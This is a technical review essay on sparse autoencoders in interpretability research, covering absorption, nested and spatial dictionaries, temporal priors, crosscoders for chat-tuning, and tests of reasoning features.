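When three fruits are present, the penalty threshold for their latents to collapse into the parent latent, "fruit", is 1.5α². When only one fruit is present at a time, no penalty is large enough to cause the collapse, because a latent for "apple" incurs the same penalty as a latent for "fruit" and reconstructs the input better. Zhang and colleagues also call this collapse absorption, although it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe.

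Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is harder to interpret. Across families of related nouns, the dictionary's structure followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on families held back for testing. But Zhang and colleagues designed this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mostly on family size. Steering with a parent's direction also had the same effect as steering with a child's.

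### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs try to reduce absorption by changing the reconstruction error, without changing the sparsity constraint. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation by themselves, likewise the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the squared errors of these reconstructions.

Suppose that, in the parent and child example, the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's is in a later one. When an input has both features, absorption means that no latent in the first group fires, so that group's reconstruction has a squared error of 2. If the parent's latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the squared error.

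This changes the implied belief about latents. When the full dictionary reconstructs an activation exactly, the extra term for the first m latents equals

‖Σ zᵢdᵢ‖², summed over the latents after the first m

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Expanding the square gives products of different latents' values, so the term does not split into one factor per latent. It also makes the same contribution more expensive from a later latent than from an early one, which amounts to a belief that a small group of broad features explains most of each activation.

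On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The BatchTopK SAE split each first letter across three latents on average, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. Matryoshka SAEs were also clearly better at isolating a single concept for removal. They explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, the kind of loss expected from the rate-distortion argument, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. These drawbacks seem small compared with the tenfold reduction in absorption.

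The protection works only between groups. A parent and child in the same group can still merge, since no partial reconstruction separates them. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* draws the group boundaries at random in each batch, but a boundary seldom falls between any given pair of neighbours in the ordering. The paper suggests that a parent and child of similar frequency may still merge for this reason. It also reports some apparent absorption in the trained SAEs, though less than in ordinary ones.

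### Features that need several dimensions

Some concepts cannot be represented along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

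A position on a circle has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. Over the whole circle they are uncorrelated but far from independent, because their squares always add up to 1. If one coordinate is 1, the other must be 0, and a factorised prior cannot represent this dependence.

The penalty, whether L0 or L1, also encourages an SAE to learn seven separate latents, one for each day, instead of the two coordinates. The seven latents reconstruct any day with one active latent and an L1 norm of 1. With two signed coordinates, both latents are usually active, and their L1 norm averages about 1.27.

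Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B represent concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, whose activations lie along curves or curved surfaces. None of the SAEs represented these concepts with a compact set of latents that spanned the right subspace. They spread each concept over many partly redundant latents, most of which covered only part of the curve or surface. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others encoded the decade.

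To find out which latents belong together, they fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to the latents' firing patterns:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't, hᵢ accounts for how often it fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive for latents that tend to fire together and negative for latents that exclude each other. If every Jᵢⱼ is zero, this is a factorised prior with a separate rate for each latent. The fitted couplings correctly grouped latents for colours, days and temperatures, but the similarity of their directions did not. This comparison used only nine latents, three for each concept. The method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, related to measurement error in scientific text.

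The days of the week may be a poor example of a continuous feature, though. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between two days on Llama-3.1-8B's circle represent times between them. If the circle represented time continuously, late on Monday should lie partway to Tuesday. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

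Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. If so, an SAE with one latent per day would describe the model fairly, and the sparsity penalty would have favoured the right answer. The latents would still not fire independently, because the same token cannot be both Monday and Tuesday. They did not test continuous concepts, such as colour, for which splitting the curve into separate latents is harder to defend.

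### What each encoder assumes about geometry

Assumptions come from the encoder as well as the penalty. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives some from the encoder by working out which activations can make a given latent fire.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so the activations that make it fire all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can fire on one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

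If we ignore offsets, doubling an activation doubles every pre-activation and leaves their ranking unchanged, so whether a TopK latent fires depends on the activation's angle, not its length. TopK can therefore separate some concepts that a flat boundary cannot, provided they differ in angle. But it uses k latents for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

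Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on clusters of points that represented concepts. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters so that no straight line could separate them from the others. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents scored about the same on both, but not very high.

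A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80 per cent at nearly every setting. A concept that fills 30 dimensions needs a group of latents to fire together, but a factorised penalty applies to each latent as if the others were off.

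Their alternative, SpaDE, replaces the weighted sums with distances. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the code is

z = sparsemax(−β × squared distances from x to the prototypes)

where β is a scaling factor. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every entry, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the number so that the rest add up to 1. If the scaled squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the code is 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A latent can then respond to a compact region, and the number of active latents can vary. The fixed total also makes the latents dependent, because one can rise only if others fall.

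SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its best latents also scored 1 on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on several of ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2. But the concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive, and a fixed total works best in that case. In ordinary text, a token can be French, part of a quotation and the name of a city at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present SpaDE as an example of how to build geometry into an SAE, not as the best design for every case.

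### Can enough data override the prior?

A defender of SAEs can reply that a factorised prior is just a default. In ordinary Bayesian estimation, a prior on a fixed quantity matters less as observations accumulate, and researchers train SAEs on billions of tokens.

This works less well for codes, because each token has its own code and only one activation to determine it, so more tokens also mean more codes to estimate. All tokens share the dictionary, but extra data can correct it only if the wrong dictionary reconstructs the activations less accurately. Under absorption, the reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the penalty determines which dictionary is learned, however many tokens there are. In a toy model with four features, absorption occurred even with 100 million activations.

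The reply is stronger when features overlap only some of the time. In the example with A and B, the dictionary with A and A + B makes an error whenever B occurs alone. With λ below 0.25, those errors outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty, so the correct dictionary has the lower loss. This result depends on the proportion of examples in which B occurs alone, not on the amount of data. A larger dictionary has room for A, B and A + B and makes no errors at all, so these examples no longer prevent it from learning A + B. This fits the finding that absorption gets worse as SAEs grow.

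The prior does not force trained latents to be independent, either. Bhalla and colleagues measured couplings between latents that persist despite the prior, and a researcher can use these couplings to regroup some of the latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues call this a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

Absorption can even make two latents negatively correlated when the features they represent are positively correlated. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, always with the parent, so their correlation is 0.40. After full absorption, the parent's latent fires only on the 20 per cent of inputs where the parent appears without the child. The two latents therefore never fire together, and their correlation is −0.11. Someone who studied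 only the latents would conclude that the two features never occur together, even though the child always occurs with the parent.

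## Are the features on one token independent of the surrounding text?

An article that has just mentioned France will probably mention it again, so a feature's activity on one token is evidence about the tokens that follow. An L1 penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior behind it treats feature activations on different tokens as independent. Lubana and colleagues prove that the priors of JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also treat these activations as independent and identically distributed across tokens.

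BatchTopK fits this description only approximately, because the tokens in a batch share one limit, which the proof replaces with a penalty. The difference is tiny when a batch has thousands of tokens, and it doesn't depend on the order of the text.

The number of active latents therefore has the same distribution at every position under the prior. In the earlier example with an L0 prior, the count is about 50, give or take 7, at both the fifth token and the five-thousandth. The count can vary by chance, but its expected value does not rise as the text goes on.

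### Nearby activations with different latents

Lubana and colleagues also prove that when the limit on active latents is too low, an SAE with a low error must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations, which they call support switching. Suppose that the activations around some point vary in m dimensions, and the SAE may use only K latents, with K less than m. If it used the same K latents throughout the neighbourhood, every reconstruction would lie in a flat region with K dimensions, which cannot cover m dimensions accurately.

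Suppose activations fill an area of a plane, and an SAE represents each one with a single active latent. Two of its latents have directions at 40° and 50°. An activation of length 1 at 44° uses the first latent, and one at 46° uses the second. These two activations are only 0.035 apart, but they use different latents. An activation of the same length at 36° is four times as far from the one at 44°, yet both use the first latent.

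The proof applies to any data with more local dimensions than the SAE has active latents, and it doesn't involve time. Its relevance to language depends on whether activations become more complex as a text goes on.

### What changes along a text

Lubana and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts from the Pile, a large public collection. They took activations at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

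d = 1 / (average squared cosine between activations from different texts)

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/k and d is k. In both models, d rose steadily with position. A control shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the same activations but removes their order. In the shuffled texts, d stayed nearly constant.

The rise in d contradicts the assumption that codes are identically distributed, since d would then be the same at every position. It is weaker evidence about the number of features on one token. If there were 1,000 perpendicular features and every token had exactly one, chosen at random, d would be 1,000 even though only one feature was active at a time. This is because d measures variety across texts, while the corollary concerns the number of features on each token and support switching depends on the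 dimensions around a single activation. I think inferring either the corollary or support switching from d is still conjecture.

Lubana and colleagues then compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The pattern of cosine similarities changed with position, so the sequence is not stationary, meaning that its statistics change along the text. They made the surrogate for this comparison by replacing each similarity with the average for that distance. This makes it constant along the text by design, as an illustration of what a stationary text would look like.

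Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80 per cent of the variance of a token's activation lies in the space spanned by the activations of the 500 tokens before it. Variance is spread unevenly across the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, so 500 activations from unrelated texts would probably also capture more than the 22 per cent or so that random directions would capture if it were spread evenly. The calculation also chooses the best combination of past activations after seeing the current one, so it measures overlap rather than prediction. When they trained a model to reconstruct activations from the context alone, it explained between 29 and 40 per cent of the variance, depending on the kind of text.

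### Temporal Feature Analysis

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each code into a predictable part and a novel part:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

It computes the two parts in order:

1. An encoder turns the earlier activations into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and gives each a weight. The weighted average of their codes is the predictable code pₜ.
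3. The method subtracts Dpₜ from the current activation, and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into the sparse novel code nₜ.
4. Training minimises the squared error of the full reconstruction, with the sparsity constraint on nₜ only.

The independence assumption now applies only to the novel codes, so the full codes can be correlated along the text. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel codes need not be independent either. The predictable code can use any number of latents, but it varies in only about 20 to 30 dimensions across a text.

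They trained this method and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the normalised squared error.

| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| Web text | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.152 |

BatchTopK does as well on web text and slightly better on code, even though its encoder processes one activation at a time. If the independence prior does harm, it mainly harms something other than reconstruction.

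The codes differ in what they represent. Lubana and colleagues separated activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and scored each code's similarity to each part from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAE codes scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they resemble the fast part more but still reflect some of the slow part.

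In 50 artificial stories with clear scene changes, predictable codes were much more alike within a scene than between scenes. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity between tokens in either case and grouped tokens mostly by word. Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" first reads as a noun but is a verb. The predictable codes linked "man" to "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while ordinary codes tended to match the misleading reading.

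These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because a weighted average of past codes will change slowly on almost any text. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary SAE whose codes are averaged over recent tokens.

An intervention gives more direct evidence. Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a long random walk over it, from which the model learned which words were neighbours. The predictable codes reproduced the layout of the grid. Replacing the last token's predictable code with another word's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Replacing the novel code worked for two of those four, and replacing ordinary SAE codes worked for none. The result is promising, but the method does not control the model reliably.

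The novel codes give readable latents much like those of an ordinary SAE, so the usual labelling methods still work on them. In a deep layer of Llama, though, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may have the right assumptions for deep layers, where the model discards context no longer needed to predict the next token.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also estimates that the added attention layer requires about a billion extra parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The paper reports worse reconstruction with this layer than with its own simpler method at an equal budget.

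### Neighbouring patches in an image

Vision models have a similar problem in two dimensions. They divide an image into patches, and an ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, although a wall or a lawn usually covers many of them. Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. Comparing patches within one image is a stronger control than shuffling patches across images, because it removes what all patches of an image share.

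Their prior splits the code of patch i into a smooth part sᵢ, shared with its neighbours, and an innovation rᵢ for local details. A thin pole in front of a wall, for example, would need innovations where it crosses the wall. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the prior is

λ₁‖S‖₁ + λ₂‖R‖₁ + (μ/2)[Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ‖R‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

where S and R collect the two parts for all patches, ‖R‖² is the sum of the squared innovations, and the other sums run over pairs of neighbours. The weight μ sets the strength of the spatial terms. The first sum penalises differences between neighbouring smooth codes. The last sum rewards differences between neighbouring innovations, and κ is just large enough to stop that reward from growing without limit. This is a Markov random field, in which a patch's code depends directly only on its neighbours. Unlike most of the priors in the earlier table, it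 is proper.

Suppose a latent's smooth values on two neighbouring patches are either 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. The L1 norm is 2 in both cases. The spatial term is zero for the first pair and 2μ for the second, so the prior now favours a latent that covers both patches.

The spatial SAE estimates a patch's smooth code from its neighbours, without using the patch, and a second encoder encodes what remains. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, Mencattini and colleagues report better concept recovery than with ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings, the same rate as the average over four types of SAE. TopK and BatchTopK versions recovered concepts better in every comparison, and ReLU versions did so in about 85 per cent. All three always reconstructed worse than their ordinary counterparts, but the JumpReLU version always reconstructed better.

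The 288 wins are weaker evidence for the prior than they seem, because the spatial SAE received the true smooth and local signals separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a related set of 159 settings, receiving the signals separately was enough to beat the ordinary SAE at least 98 per cent of the time, even without a spatial penalty. Adding a weak spatial penalty, which isolates the effect of the prior, improved recovery further in 91 to 96 per cent of settings, depending on the measure. A strong penalty often made recovery worse.

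On real DINOv2 activations, the spatial SAE had to infer both parts itself. Mencattini and colleagues used photographs with regions labelled by class, such as "grass", and found the best latent for each class. Normalised F1 is that latent's F1 score as a percentage of a linear probe's. All the SAEs below have about 16 active latents per patch.

| Type | Normalised F1, ordinary | Normalised F1, spatial | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial |
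|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7% | 39.1% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2% | 41.4% |

A language model that rated the latents without knowing their source also gave higher scores to the spatial SAEs. The loss in reconstruction was largest for fine detail, where the gap in variance explained reached 37 percentage points. The gap was still 11 points for the broadest patterns.

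Mencattini and colleagues call the loss in reconstruction modest and argue that reconstruction is the wrong target. The spatial version's advantage depends on holding the number of active latents fixed. With 256 active latents, the spatial TopK SAE explained 69.1 per cent of the variance and had a normalised F1 of 57.3, almost the same as the ordinary TopK SAE with 16. Someone who needs that level of reconstruction gains nothing from the spatial version and has 16 times as many active latents to read.

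### Does the wrong prior do any harm?

A language model computes each activation from the preceding text, so the activation may already contain the contextual information an SAE needs. If two neighbouring activations both contain a strong France feature, the SAE can detect it in both, whatever its prior.

Under an independent prior, one token's activation can't be used to interpret another's. Suppose a latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens overall, but on 80 per cent of tokens that follow one where it fired. Under independence, the spike-and-slab formula gives a threshold of 3.0 noise standard deviations. If the prior instead uses the 80 per cent rate after a token where the latent fired, the formula gives a reward for firing rather than a penalty, so even a weak reading should count. On such a token, both priors count a reading of 6 standard deviations as firing, but the independent prior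 misses a reading of 2.

Luo and colleagues looked for such leftover signals in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with no temporal prior. For each latent, they measured the activation's projection onto the latent's direction when the latent fired and again some tokens later. For example, if the usual projection is 1, the average on firing is 5, and the average ten tokens later is 2, a quarter of the rise remains. The rise faded more slowly in real documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents, so its persistence reflects more than grammar within a sentence.

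They then added a weighted copy of an earlier token's code to the current token's reconstruction. This reduced the error on new text, though the improvement shrank as the distance between the tokens grew. Codes from the shuffled control gave no such improvement. Ordinary SAEs therefore leave some contextual information out of their codes. However, the SAEs tested here had only 20 active latents per token, well below the estimate of about 200 for Gemma in *Sparse but Wrong*. With more active latents, they might have captured some of the missing information without using context.

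A cleaner test changes the training loss while the encoder still receives one activation at a time. Mencattini and colleagues did this with a version of their spatial SAE. Adding the spatial penalty raised normalised F1 in all 14 matched comparisons, by a median of 6.5 points, and lowered the variance explained by 5.5 points. The encoder had no new information about the neighbours, so the gain came from learning different latents.

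Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar in language models. They set aside a fifth of the latents for high-level features and trained them to have similar codes on adjacent tokens but different codes on tokens from elsewhere in the batch. The encoder again receives only the current activation. On exam questions, these SAEs were much better than ordinary ones at identifying a token's subject area and which question it came from, with little or no loss on parts of speech, and their reconstruction stayed competitive. The activations already contained this context, but the ordinary loss did little to make the SAE represent it in a few readable latents.

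Choosing in advance which latents should change slowly is itself a strong assumption. Luo and colleagues let each latent learn how long it should last. Their Persistent SAE keeps a running state

hₜ = r hₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)aₜ

where aₜ is the latent's new sparse activation and r is its learned persistence, between 0 and 0.999. With r = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the state remains after ten tokens. Most latents learned to fade quickly and a few to last much longer. A probe on the slowest latents predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one on latents selected using the subject labels. Reconstruction stayed competitive even when the decoder could use only 20 entries of the state per token. Adding a running average to a finished SAE worked less well than learning the latents and their persistence together.

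Even with a learned persistence, features are assumed to fade steadily after they fire. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) argues against the smoothness assumption in temporal SAEs, because conceptual latents often fire at scattered positions across a passage. Its SAE is trained on the average activation over a whole span, so the positions don't matter. But averaging makes brief features hard to detect. A feature that fires with strength 10 on 2 of 200 tokens contributes only 0.1 to the average.

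## Which interpretability claims have mismatched priors distorted?

Of the four interpretability claims below, only the one about the effects of chat training clearly fails because of the sparsity penalty. Weak tests, limited data and optimisation explain much of what went wrong with the other three.

### New features after chat training

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A crosscoder is a dictionary shared by the two models. It computes one code per token from both models' activations, and each latent has a separate direction for reconstructing each model's activation. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 and found latents whose direction for the base model had shrunk to nearly zero. The hypothesis was that these latents represented concepts created by chat training.

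Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that an L1 penalty can produce such latents from concepts that both models have. The crosscoder's penalty is

λ Σ zᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

where bᵢ and cᵢ are latent i's directions in the base and chat models. It causes two kinds of error.

The first, complete shrinkage, is ordinary SAE soft thresholding applied to each model separately. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the latent's code is 1 whenever it fires, and λ = 1. With squared error, the best lengths for the two directions are 2.5 and 0, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. An ordinary L1 SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations would instead penalise √(‖b‖² + ‖c‖²). This shrinks both lengths by the same factor, to about 2.50 and 0.33, so the concept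 still appears in both models. The error therefore depends on penalising the two lengths separately as well as on using L1.

The second error is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has a direction of length 1 in each model, or with two latents that fire together, one for each model. The reconstruction is identical, and with a code of 1 the L1 penalty is 2 in both cases. The penalty is not reduced when both models share a concept, just as L1 is not reduced when France and Paris occur together. Because the two solutions have exactly the same loss, more data cannot settle the choice between them. BatchTopK counts one active latent in the first case and two in the second, so it favours the shared latent.

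To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each seemingly chat-only latent's contribution best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The ratio reveals decoupling when computed on the crosscoder's reconstructions and shrinkage when computed on the reconstruction errors.

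In the table, a latent counts as new if its direction in the original model is at most a fifth as long as in the further-trained model, and as false if its ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Comparison | New latents, L1 | False, L1 | New latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
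| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The number of L1 latents that pass depends heavily on the cut-off. In Gemma's base–chat comparison, 982 of the 3,176 had both ratios below 0.6, but only 13 had both below 0.2. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the largest difference in length, 2,035 had both ratios below 0.6 and 301 had both below 0.2. BatchTopK therefore found fewer apparently new latents but more that were largely specific to the chat model.

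An intervention by Minder and colleagues supports this. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the predictions remained from the chat model's normal ones. Adding every latent closed 78 per cent of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response, under either penalty. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the larger difference in length closed 50 per cent and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the larger difference did no better than the other half. Ranking the L1 latents by the corrected ratios instead gave nearly the same result as BatchTopK. The two crosscoders captured about the same information, but under L1 the lengths did not show which latents mattered.

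The surviving latents include several for different kinds of refusal, one for false statements by the user, and one for questions about Gemma's own experiences. About 40 per cent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that separate a user's messages from the model's. Steering with a latent for harmful requests made Gemma initially refuse to explain how to make cheese.

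BatchTopK is also biased, but towards shared latents. It favors a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1 in a single model, so the count of 134 could be too low. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more latents that appeared new, but no more that passed their checks. The two crosscoders also started from directions of different lengths, so the penalty was not the only difference in training. The penalty is still the best explanation for the false latents, because the two errors follow from the loss and the checks found both.

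Even a latent that passes may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of L1 latents with nearly identical directions, with one latent in each pair exclusive to each model. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. Chat training may have changed when the model uses those concepts without creating new ones, and a crosscoder cannot distinguish such a change from a new concept.

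### Reasoning features

Several studies have looked for reasoning features by comparing how strongly latents fire on step-by-step solutions and on other text. The latents with the largest differences get labels such as "reflection" or "backtracking". But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", and a latent for those words would also show a large difference.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes this confusion more likely. They model an activation from a reasoning text as

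h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and g is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The vector g is Gaussian noise spread evenly over k − 1 other dimensions, with an expected squared length of 1. Even with a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions, an L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from every coordinate.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.25, and the cue keeps a value of 0.75 however large k is. If g covers 4 dimensions, its coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, and the code keeps about 42 per cent of g's energy. If g covers 100 dimensions, the typical size is 0.1, and the code keeps 0.2 per cent. Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered energy falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, and prove a similar theorem for TopK.

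The theorem has limited relevance to their experiments because most of the SAEs in the main experiments are McDougall and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 3, which do not shrink the values they keep. With the same threshold of 0.25 and 100 dimensions, JumpReLU would preserve about 10 per cent of g's energy, though this share also approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows.

The model also assumes that the varying part shares no direction across texts. Even without a penalty, each latent for g would average zero over reasoning texts, and the cue would still stand out in the comparison. The penalty explains why the varying part disappears from the code, but the absence of a single reasoning latent follows from the model's assumptions.

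The experiments do not depend on the theorem. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became significantly more active, counting weak effects with a standardised difference as small as 0.2. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent showed a difference of at least 0.8, which is conventionally considered large.

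Another language model then searched for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. In up to ten rounds per latent, it proposed what the latent detected, wrote non-reasoning text to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text to suppress it. The non-reasoning text had to activate the latent to at least half its maximum, and the paraphrases had to keep it below a twentieth. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

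This is strong evidence against the labels, but the tests are strict. Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest response to any of several kinds of insertion, which makes an effect easier to find. A latent that detected reasoning imperfectly could also fail against an adversary with ten attempts. A small steering experiment also gave the labels no support. Pushing activations strongly along three of the top latents lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition for two of them and left it unchanged for the third. It lowered accuracy on difficult science questions for all three, though pushes that large can damage a model whatever the direction represents.

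The selection method probably accounts for much of the original error. Even when applied to the model's own neurons, it would favour those that respond to cue words, because the two kinds of text differ in vocabulary. The main experiments do not compare penalties, so the argument that the prior contributed to the error remains theoretical. Measuring that contribution would require repeating the tests on SAEs that differ only in their penalty.

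The latents still separate reasoning texts from other texts, with average standardised differences between 0.68 and 1.04. They may be useful for detecting a style of writing. The model could also represent reasoning across many latents, which tests of single latents would miss.

### Readable latents and good reconstruction

Researchers often take accurate reconstructions and readable latents as signs that an SAE has found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this inference on artificial data with known features and on real activations, where it compares trained SAEs with partly random ones.

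The artificial data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 were active at a time, independently of one another, and their strengths followed a log-normal distribution with a median of 1. The SAEs matched the data in number of latents and average L0. In one version of the data, every feature was equally common.

That version matches the priors behind BatchTopK and L0 almost perfectly, apart from the log-normal strengths. This includes the variation in the number of active features, which averages around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the BatchTopK SAE, meaning a cosine above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, even though its prior wrongly fixes the number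 of active latents at exactly 20 for every input.

Mismatched firing rates or counts cannot explain this result, since the better-matched prior did worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves the optimiser less room to find alternative solutions. Interference also makes the task very hard for a one-layer encoder. If every active feature had strength 1 and the encoder projected the input onto the true directions, about 40 absent features would get values above 1 on a typical input, twice the number of features present.

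In a second version, the features' firing rates ranged from about 0.0003 to 6 per cent. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. They recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. The assumption of equal rates is false here, but reconstruction error is a simpler explanation, because missing a feature that fires three times in a million inputs hardly affects the average error.

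For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts fixed at random values:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder may change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while its thresholds and the decoder learn.

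The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a label from one latent. Editing measures how well changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
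| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also nearly as readable as the fully trained one's, with average automated scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on these metrics. But in their own tests across three model layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

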